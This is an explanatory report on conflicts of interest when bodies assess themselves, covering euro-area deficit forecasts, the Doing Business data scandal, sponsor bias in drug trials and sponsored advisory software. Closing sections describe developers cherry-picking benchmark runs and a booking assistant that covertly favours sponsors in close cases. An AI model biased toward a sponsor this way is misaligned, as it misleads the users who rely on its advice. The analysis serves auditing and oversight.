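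Honest optimism can't easily explain the break at 3%, because private forecasters were willing to predict deficits above the limit for the same countries in the same years, and they were usually right. This comparison is limited, since before the crisis the private budget forecasts for euro members came almost entirely from France, Germany and Italy. A general wish to make the economy look good also wouldn't make forecasts cluster just inside a legal limit.

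Readers could also have used the gap between governments' and private forecasters' predictions as an early warning. When a government was one point of GDP more optimistic than private forecasters about the next year's budget, its eventual error was about 0.9 points larger.

Some official forecasts also serve as goals. A finance minister who expects departments to overspend may publish an ambitious forecast to keep them under pressure. Such forecasts will be too optimistic on average, even if the minister does not intend to mislead anyone. People who know the forecasts are goals can allow for this, but a lender who takes them at face value will be misled.

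A target can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel suggests that the government may have wanted to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Forecasts were also too pessimistic in Chile, where panels of outside experts set two of the key assumptions.

The evidence suggests that shared optimism accounts for most of the average error, and that the deficit ceiling added to the optimism of forecasts by the governments most at risk of breaking it. The statistics can't show whether any minister ordered a higher growth figure or whether officials just found the convenient assumption easier to believe.

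### Altering the record

An organisation under pressure can also change figures about the present, even though these are easier to check than forecasts. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. In October 2017 a manager approved the 2018 edition for printing with China in 85th place, down from 78th the year before. The edition published two weeks later had China back in 78th place.

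The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed events from emails, interviews and building entry records. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about China's ranking. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for other options. Staff considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of an average, but the same change would have helped competing countries.

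A small group of managers then worked with Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva, to find figures they could change. They looked for ones that were open to some reasonable doubt and could be changed with little effect on the rest of the report. Like forecasts, such figures were hard to prove wrong. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so giving China more credit for it would not change any other country's score. This and two other changes raised China's score by nearly a point and restored its old rank.

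Staff also changed data in the 2020 edition, raising Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the reforms that *Doing Business* measured, and the investigators concluded that the change was probably meant in part to reward the country. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that Saudi Arabia would do well. A related correction changed the United Arab Emirates' data but not its rank.

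Azerbaijan lost points because Djankov did not believe its reforms were real, even after staff had checked most of them. He maintained that leaving them out was correct. This was also interference with the data, but the investigators attributed it to his distrust of the country rather than to financial influence.

Responsibility for the changes to China's data remains disputed. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered them, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of improper conduct. They concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had applied pressure to change specific figures. Djankov denied revising the report, but the investigators did not find his denial credible. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board kept her on, saying that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted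 improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

In the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), nine of the 15 team members interviewed said they had come under pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Those eight had reported the manipulation themselves in June 2020, nearly three years after the first changes. According to Machen and colleagues, the team had feared retaliation from Djankov and came forward only after he had left the Bank. Some were on short-term contracts and risked losing the right to stay in the United States.

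The audit also found records that someone could have used to detect the problem sooner. Across three editions, staff made 112 changes after the draft had been circulated within the Bank for comment. Nine of them had no adequate written reason, and staff later reported the same nine. Five of those nine had passed the team's usual three layers of review, which offered little protection against pressure from above.

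In December 2020 the Bank published corrections. According to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, China should have been 85th, Saudi Arabia should not have led the list of improvers, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten. The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the outside investigation.

Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, has stronger protection against late changes. The Bank's *General Methodology* promises clear approval procedures, public data and results that others can reproduce. For the 2025 edition, reviewers ran the code themselves. *B-READY 2025* also lists a digital fingerprint for every data file, so that anyone with access to a file can tell whether it has changed. These fingerprints can't show whether the expert judgements in a file were honest when they were entered.

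### Estimates made for the body they judge

A ministry that used an AI model to forecast its deficit would have the same conflict of interest, as would a company that used one to estimate the risks of its own products. The operator could put a generous growth assumption in the system prompt. Even if the model calculated each run correctly from its inputs, the operator could run it fifty times with slightly different assumptions and publish a result that met the target. Investment banks did something similar when they adjusted their deals until the rating software gave the grade they wanted.

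Automation could also remove people like those who exposed the *Doing Business* changes. At least eight staff members took part in altering those figures, and any of them could have spoken up. One person might be able to change an AI system's assumptions without involving anyone who might report it.

Written records would then matter more. An outside auditor would need every run, including the discarded ones, and a dated reason for each change in the assumptions, all stored where the operator could not delete them. The auditor should also have an independent forecast made at about the same time. Private forecasters were already predicting deficits above 3% of GDP in euro countries whose governments were not, so an auditor comparing the forecasts could have noticed a problem years before the actual deficits were known.

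## Clinical trials that favour their sponsors

A drug company that tests its own product can get a convenient result without altering any figures, because it decides which treatments to compare, in which patients and for how long. A finance ministry can similarly bring its forecast under a deficit ceiling by choosing a convenient growth assumption. Doctors rely on published trials for advice, and the sponsor, the company that pays for a trial, is usually also the party that configures it. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had entered the data without the involvement of the company or its contractors in only one of them.

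### How a randomized trial works

In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. One group might get a new drug while the other gets an older drug or a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Chance makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so any later difference comes from either the treatment or luck. In a *double-blind* trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know which treatment each patient is getting.

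The researchers also choose a *primary outcome*, the main measure of success. In a depression trial this might be the share of patients whose symptom score falls by at least half within eight weeks. They call a difference *statistically significant* if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

These precautions make the comparison between the groups trustworthy, but even a flawlessly run trial can be unfair or of little use if it compares a new drug with a badly chosen rival.

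### Choosing the rival, the patients and the measure

Most drugs look better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. In Germany, a public body, the Federal Joint Committee, names the established treatment with which each new drug should be compared. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* (Glaus, Herrle and colleagues, 2026) used the committee's reports to check 321 uses of new drugs that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2024. Only 58% had a trial against a suitable treatment in at least one group of patients. That share fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024, partly because more drugs were approved on trials with no comparison group. The study did not compare company trials with independent ones, so it shows how much freedom sponsors have but not whether they abuse it. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients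 With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials, found a strong association between who paid for a trial and what the drug was compared with.

A sponsor can also choose a suitable rival drug but give patients too much of it, which causes more side effects, or too little, which makes it less effective. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) looked for this in trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Its manufacturer's own trials used doses such as 2 to 6 mg, but competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed 12 mg. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often limited olanzapine to 15 mg a day, although its most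 effective dose was 20 mg. The earliest risperidone trials probably began before the evidence on dosing was available, so their high doses may have been honest mistakes.

The choice of patients can also favour the sponsor. Several newer drugs were tested against risperidone when it had been on sale for more than five years. Some patients in those trials could already have tried risperidone without success, which would put it at a disadvantage, and the reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded them. Oostrom (2024) gives another example in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial that found the herbal remedy St John's wort ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates did not believe it worked for such people.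 In their report, the trial's researchers had criticised earlier studies, which were more favourable to the herb, for using inadequate doses of antidepressants.

A sponsor can settle a trial's result in advance by choosing which outcome to measure. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, the drug will predictably do better in a trial that compares weight gain with a drug known to cause a lot. Other trials aim to show only that a drug is not much worse than its rival, and the sponsor has to define "much worse". Heres and colleagues found two such trials that would have accepted a drug as equivalent even if it might have had only slightly more than 60% of its rival's effect.

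### Choices made once results arrive

A sponsor that looks at the results during a trial can stop the trial while its drug is ahead. If two drugs are equally good, a single test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference by luck. If the researchers instead test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, unless they correct for the repeated tests. Oostrom cites interviews in which trial managers named early stopping as one way conflicts of interest can affect a trial.

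Researchers also choose how to analyse the results, especially how to handle patients who drop out. In Oostrom's sample of psychiatric trials, an average of 29% of patients dropped out. Researchers can count only the patients who stayed, or they can use each dropout's last recorded score. If people leave because a drug isn't helping them, the first method makes the drug look more effective than it is. Heres and colleagues cite a report that presented a significant result from the first method in detail, although the second had found no significant difference. Running many tests also makes a significant result more likely. With 20 independent tests of a drug that does nothing, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

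Finally, the way a trial is written up can favour the sponsor. One abstract that Heres and colleagues examined described in detail a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did better, but mentioned the drug's disadvantages without saying whether they were statistically significant.

To measure the combined effect of such choices, Heres and colleagues replaced the drugs' names in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two physicians who did not know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on every abstract, and judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had funded them.

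The researchers could not prove that any particular dose or entry rule had changed a result. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think the companies had set out to mislead anyone. Their findings are therefore evidence of bias in the sponsors' favour, but not of tampering.

### Trials that never reach the journals

A company can also run several fair trials and publish only the ones whose results it likes. Outsiders normally can't count the unpublished trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can. Companies must register with it every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, state their methods in advance and then report the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564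 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

"Questionable" trials include those that missed their primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%.

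The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but by less than the journal articles indicated. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit in standard deviations, which allow comparison between trials with different symptom scales. The benefit was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, or 32% higher. The articles overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies held them back. Among drugs whose makers had no stake in the trial, weak results were only slightly less likely to be published than strong ones, so journals were apparently willing to print weak results. The link between a good result and publication was much stronger for sponsored drugs.

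Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, after journals and US law had begun to require more openness. Journal articles matched the FDA's findings for 7 of 15 negative trials, up from about one in ten in the earlier comparison. The articles' exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, but the newer drugs also had a smaller true benefit, so the articles still overstated it by about a fifth.

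One of the four, vilazodone, had two positive trials, both published in journals, and five negative ones, none of which were published there. Three of the negative trials tested only doses below the 40 mg used in the positive trials, so they may be weak evidence of how well the drug works at that dose, but a doctor searching the journals could not judge this without finding the trials.

### Why quality checks miss the bias

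The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. It combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs or medical devices by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

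Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on the standard checks for bias, which cover how researchers randomised patients, whether they hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, how many patients they lost track of and whether they reported outcomes selectively. The industry studies, which favoured their sponsors more often, did about as well as the others on all of these checks and better on blinding.

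Part of the explanation is that the checks assess whether a trial answered its question properly, and a sponsor can gain its advantage by choosing the question. A trial can be perfectly randomised and still give a rival drug at three times its best dose. The checks also cover only one trial at a time, so they can't detect missing trials. Even selective reporting within a trial can be hard to see from the article alone. Of the 11 articles in the 2008 antidepressant study that contradicted the FDA, nine left out the disappointing result for the original primary outcome, and a reviewer without the FDA's file might have found nothing wrong with them.

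Publishing the protocol doesn't necessarily solve this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-funded trials, 89% of which favoured the sponsor. The share was 90% when the full protocol was available and 84% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A public protocol lets readers see that a sponsor tested its product against a weak rival, but it doesn't prevent the sponsor from doing so.

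Auditing an adviser with a checklist has the same problem. A perfect score is evidence only about the items on the list, and a sponsor that knows the list can meet every item and seek its advantage elsewhere. The auditor also needs to know who chose the comparison, what the alternatives were and how many other tests were run. Medicine's reporting rules have moved some way in this direction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, recommends that trial reports describe the funder's part in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, so that readers can consider, for instance, whether the comparison was relevant.

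### Do companies simply back winners?

Companies' trials could come out in their favour more often even if every trial was fair. A late-stage trial costs an average of $35 million, so a sensible company tests the drugs it expects to do well. The Cochrane figures can't rule out this explanation, because they come mostly from comparing trials of different drugs.

The contradictory schizophrenia trials are one problem for this defence. If one manufacturer's trials show its drug to be better overall and its rival's trials show the reverse, the two companies can't both have the better drug. But there were few such trials, and they differed in their patients and doses.

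Oostrom tested the explanation more directly by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. In placebo trials of paroxetine that involved the drug's maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved and 31% of those on the placebo did, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the gap was 2 points.

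Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. That increase is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Oostrom also confirmed part of the companies' defence, finding that they funded trials of more effective drugs and compared them with weaker rivals. But neither practice can explain the difference, because it remains when trials compare the same two drugs.

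Timing could explain some of the effect. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may win approval after lucky results that later trials fail to match. Adjusting for years since approval reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. The trials also looked similar in length, dose, patient age and severity of illness, and these features explained almost none of the effect, although the estimate was imprecise.

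Selective publication explained more. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find cut the effect by 20%. Many others were probably missing, because the sample contained results for only 23% of comparable registered trials. By Oostrom's rough calculation, including all the missing trials would remove about 90% of the effect if they resembled the unpublished ones in the sample. Publishing only the best trials inflates the result much as rating shopping does, even if every trial is conducted honestly.

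Comparing the same pair of drugs therefore answers most of the "backing winners" defence, at least for antidepressants. But a company may know which patients its drug suits, and recruit them, in ways the published averages don't reveal. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show a significant effect on their own.

Research across medicine as a whole finds smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials and compared trials that addressed similar questions. It found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's benefit. However, trials that the funder was likely to have influenced directly exaggerated the benefit by an average of 12%. A larger project, described in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated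 Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), has a preliminary estimate of about 10% exaggeration for commercial funding in general, based on about a fifth of its trials.

Some fields show no clear pattern. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials in Hand Surgery*, 46.9% of industry-funded trials had a positive primary outcome, against 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that researchers should abandon the idea of funding bias, because nobody can assume that an industry study's results differ from those of other studies. That is a fair warning against dismissing any single trial because a company paid for it, but a weak reason to abandon the idea, since the same drugs did better in Oostrom's data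 when their makers were involved. The size of the bias seems to depend on the field and on how much control the funder has, and the money alone may matter less than the decisions the funder gets to make.

### When AI developers choose the test

AI developers often publish their own models' scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer that chooses the benchmark has much the same freedom as a drug company designing a trial. It can compare its new model with a rival's older one, or give the rival model less time to reason and a poorly written prompt, much as the schizophrenia trials gave rival drugs at unsuitable doses. It can also pick questions from subjects its model handles well, or a scoring rule that rewards its model's style.

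A developer can also repeat the test and publish only the best result. Suppose a model answers 70% of all possible questions correctly. The developer draws ten separate sets of 200 questions, tests the model on each and reports only the highest score, which will average about 75%. A rival of equal ability that takes the test once will average 70% and look clearly worse. Every answer and score is genuine, so an auditor who checks only the published test will find no mistake.

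The same freedom could hide bias in an AI adviser. A booking website that wanted to show that commissions did not influence its assistant could test it on flights where one option was obviously better. A slightly biased assistant would still choose correctly each time, so the website could truthfully report a perfect score even though the assistant favoured sponsors in close cases.

Heres and colleagues suggested that a company testing a rival's drug should ask the rival to propose the dose. An AI developer could likewise let its competitors choose the settings for their own models. Outsiders can also repeat an AI test far more cheaply than a drug trial, provided that the developer publishes the questions and settings. But published questions can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Repeating a published test also doesn't reveal the tests a developer decided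 not to publish. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because the companies had to register them with a regulator before the results were known.

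## Advisory software found to serve a sponsor

A single setting in software affects everyone who uses it, whereas a company that wants favourable clinical trials has to arrange one for each drug. US authorities have acted against three kinds of advisory software that favoured their owner or a sponsor: a medical records program that prompted doctors to consider opioids, airline reservation systems that listed their owners' flights first, and an automated investment service that kept part of its clients' money in cash.

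### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic health records software to tens of thousands of US healthcare providers. The software was free because drug advertising funded the company, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government’s Effort*. It displayed alerts suggesting a test or treatment based on the patient's record. Drug companies could legally sponsor these alerts if the alerts followed accepted medical guidelines.

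In July 2016 Practice Fusion introduced an alert about pain that Purdue Pharma had sponsored. Purdue sold OxyContin and two other *extended-release* opioids, which act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion later admitted how the alert came about in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The document calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X", but the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* records Purdue's guilty plea in November 2020 for its part in the scheme.

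When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its leading opioid, and Practice Fusion proposed an alert based on Purdue's sales objectives. The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release ones.

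Practice Fusion estimated Purdue's return from how many patients would start or switch to Purdue's drugs and how long they would stay on them. In one version, it predicted 2,777 extra patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Practice Fusion put the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost, but Purdue's marketing staff first expected a return of 2 to 1, and later 1.31 to 1, according to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020).

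Practice Fusion knew it was illegal to sell alerts based on such returns. An employee told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them to Purdue in person. The contract promised that the alert would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product. Purdue paid $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. Of this, $815,100 was for the alert and the rest was for an analysis of past patient records.

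### How the alert worked

Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. The company's director of online marketing, who was not a doctor, suggested letting doctors tick a box to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. Purdue's head of marketing asked to see a mock-up before approving the project, and a Practice Fusion salesman revised the draft to list extended-release opioids as a treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain.

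The finished alert had three stages. The first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the doctor to write a treatment plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

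A menu then listed ten options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. The seventh was opioid therapy, with "long-acting/extended release" in brackets. The menu named no brand and did not rank the options, so it would have looked neutral to a doctor. It favoured Purdue because it listed extended-release opioids for patients who should not have been considered for them, and because the prompts kept drawing doctors' attention to pain.

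The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, while the companies were still designing the alert. Staff at both companies read the guideline but did not follow it. The alert also departed from the federal quality measure attached to the contract.

| Official guidance | Practice Fusion's alert |
|---|---|
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Offered them for less severe pain, including separate episodes of short-term pain |
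| Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release ones to patients who had never taken opioids |
| Prefer treatments other than opioids | Listed opioids on equal terms with the alternatives |
| Write a treatment plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Prompted for a plan only if the pain was chronic or repeatedly scored 4 or more |

The companies took most of the menu from a medical journal article about opioid abuse, which warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. They added opioids to its list of treatments and left out its advice on reducing the risk of addiction.

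### Evidence that prescribing changed

In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared in 21 million patient visits and reached 97,000 healthcare providers in under five months. Prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's data also showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share of any treatment it compared, though these patients may have been harder to treat.

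A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had doubts about the alert and considered pausing it. The material Practice Fusion sent for a legal review did not mention the commercial purpose, and the alert continued. The companies later presented a poster reporting that opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2% of the treatments recorded in care plans. According to the charges, they did not report what doctors had prescribed. Some of the antidepressant articles that Turner and colleagues examined also left out the most important outcome.

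By spring 2019 the alert had gone off about 230 million times, but doctors could ignore it, so this count does not measure its effect. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, though those doctors may have seen more patients in pain. Prosecutors also claimed that the alert caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The company did not admit this, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) would require it to do so if it broke the agreement's terms and failed to fix the breach.

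*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows the average number of long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor each year under Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

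| Period | Practice Fusion users | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, mostly with the alert | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, mostly after its removal | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Prescriptions fell in both groups as concern about opioids grew, but they fell less among Practice Fusion's users. After adjusting for differences between doctors and their patients, Li and Zhou estimated that the alert raised long-acting opioid prescriptions by 5.9% while it was running, or about 0.8 prescriptions per doctor each year. They found no increase in short-acting opioids, so a general difference in attitudes to opioids is a less likely explanation.

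The estimated effect was larger after the alert's removal, at 11.6%. Li and Zhou attribute this to habits that doctors formed while using the alert. The effect also appeared among doctors who moved to another city and so probably had new patients, which suggests that dependence among existing patients was not the only cause. It was smaller in states where more people searched online for Practice Fusion after the settlement. But the gap could also have widened after the alert's removal because the two groups were diverging for some other reason. The estimates stay statistically significant only if any such divergence was no more than about three quarters of the largest one seen before the alert.

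### An investigation that began with a missing brain scan

The investigation that exposed Practice Fusion began with medical records software made by another company, eClinicalWorks. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, traces it to the death of Annette Monachelli, who had a brain haemorrhage in 2013. Her husband sued her doctor for failing to order a scan, but her electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one and that it never took place. Owen Foster, the federal lawyer defending the clinic, began to suspect the software.

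The family settled before anyone established whether the software was to blame. Foster's office went on to investigate eClinicalWorks for fraud, and the company paid $155 million in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing. The prosecutors used what they had learned to examine other suppliers, including Practice Fusion. They uncovered the opioid deal during a civil fraud investigation, without a whistleblower bringing them the case.

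Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and it tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018, prosecutors warned the company that they did not consider it cooperative, and they then carried out part of the investigation in secret. The company began to cooperate and removed all its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

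In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay a criminal fine of $25.4 million, give up the money it had received from Purdue, and pay $118.6 million to settle civil claims, for a total of $145 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil claims also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's features, none of which the company admitted.

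Under the settlement, an independent body had to approve any future sponsored alert. That body later resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied it adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of its expenses unpaid and failed to replace it. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine in 2022 and accepted an 11-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

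### Airlines that ranked their own flights first

From 1976, American Airlines and United Airlines installed terminals for their computer systems, Sabre and Apollo respectively, in US travel agencies. An agent who entered a route and date saw flights from many airlines, often spread over several screens. Agents usually booked a flight from the first screen. The systems' owners wrote ranking formulas that favoured their own flights, and other airlines could pay for a better position. The order steered agents toward the owner's flights even when all the flight details were correct.

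American Airlines' president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was the competitive reason for creating the system. Rival airlines could see where their flights appeared, and they complained to the government.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. They prohibited the systems' operators from using an airline's identity to rank flights in the main display. Operators also had to disclose the ranking criteria, and the weight given to each, to anyone who asked.

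The rules ended open preference, but an airline that owned a system could still choose ranking criteria that suited its own schedule. Airlines also learned to design flights for the rankings. Two airlines could share flight codes to make a connection between them look like a single airline's service, which the systems tended to rank higher. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, let them expire in 2004, after US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

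### Schwab's cash holdings

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, launched in March 2015, is a robo-adviser, a service that chooses and manages investments automatically. Schwab charged no advisory fee, unlike most robo-advisers. It kept a fixed share of each account in cash, deposited the cash at its own bank and lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients.

The share held in cash ranged from 6% to 29.4%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). If a client's other investments earn five percentage points more than cash in a year, holding 6% in cash costs the client 0.3% of the account, and holding 29.4% costs about 1.5%. In a falling market, the cash would reduce the client's losses, so a large cash holding does not by itself prove bad advice.

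Schwab told clients that it used a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" to decide how much cash their portfolios held. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that the SEC alleged Schwab had set the amount to make up for charging no fee. Schwab's own analyses had shown that clients would earn less under most market conditions as a result, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

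Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to the affected clients and to have an independent consultant review its compliance policies. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier. Days before the settlement, a federal judge had dismissed a class action in which clients accused Schwab of breaching its legal duty to them (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The SEC charged Schwab with misleading clients, not with holding cash, so a firm could still earn money this way if it described the arrangement honestly.

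### What users could see and what investigators could read

| | Practice Fusion | Airline systems | Schwab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | When prompts appeared and which treatments they listed | Order of flights | Share of each account in cash |
| Visible to users | Prompts and menu | List of flights | Amount of cash |
| Hidden from users | Purdue's payment and part in the design | Ranking formula | Reason for the amount |
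| Duration | 2 years 9 months | Up to 8 years | 3 years 8 months |
| Who exposed it | Prosecutors already investigating records software | Rival airlines | SEC |
| Effect of the remedy | Ended the alert, but oversight ran into trouble | Ended open preference, but not indirect advantages | Compensated clients, but did not ban the cash holdings |

In all three cases, users could see the advice but had no easy way to tell why they were getting it. The rival airlines were better placed to tell than most users, because they knew their own flights and lost money whenever a system pushed them down the list. A patient who received the wrong painkiller had no comparable way to notice a pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that one dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion's software for five years said she didn't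 remember seeing the alert.

The evidence of intent is also clearer in some cases than in others. American openly defended its ranking, and Practice Fusion's emails show that it designed the alert to sell opioids. The evidence against Schwab supports a commercial motive, but the company never admitted one.

Purdue could reach tens of thousands of doctors through a single setting, without sending a sales representative to any of them. The setting also made the evidence easier to collect, because investigators could compare one menu with one guideline instead of reconstructing thousands of conversations. The menu showed what the alert did, but investigators needed the emails, contracts and sales forecasts to show why it did so. More than 400 of those documents went online in April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion,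 Inc.’s Resolution* (2020).

An AI adviser's system prompt could provide similar evidence if the operator kept earlier versions. But prosecutors had to use legal powers to obtain Practice Fusion's records, and its staff had already tried to keep the most incriminating figures out of the written proposal. An operator that expects an investigation may be more careful about what it writes down.

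## AI assistants told to favour a sponsor

Practice Fusion and Purdue took more than a year to turn Purdue's sales goals into an alert. The operator of an AI assistant can attempt something similar by adding a sentence to the system prompt. An advertisement may influence the assistant's answer even without such an instruction if the model reads it before answering.

### How added text changes a recommendation

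An AI model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is from all the text in its input: the system prompt, the user's question, any search results and what it has written so far. Changing any of that text can change the recommendation.

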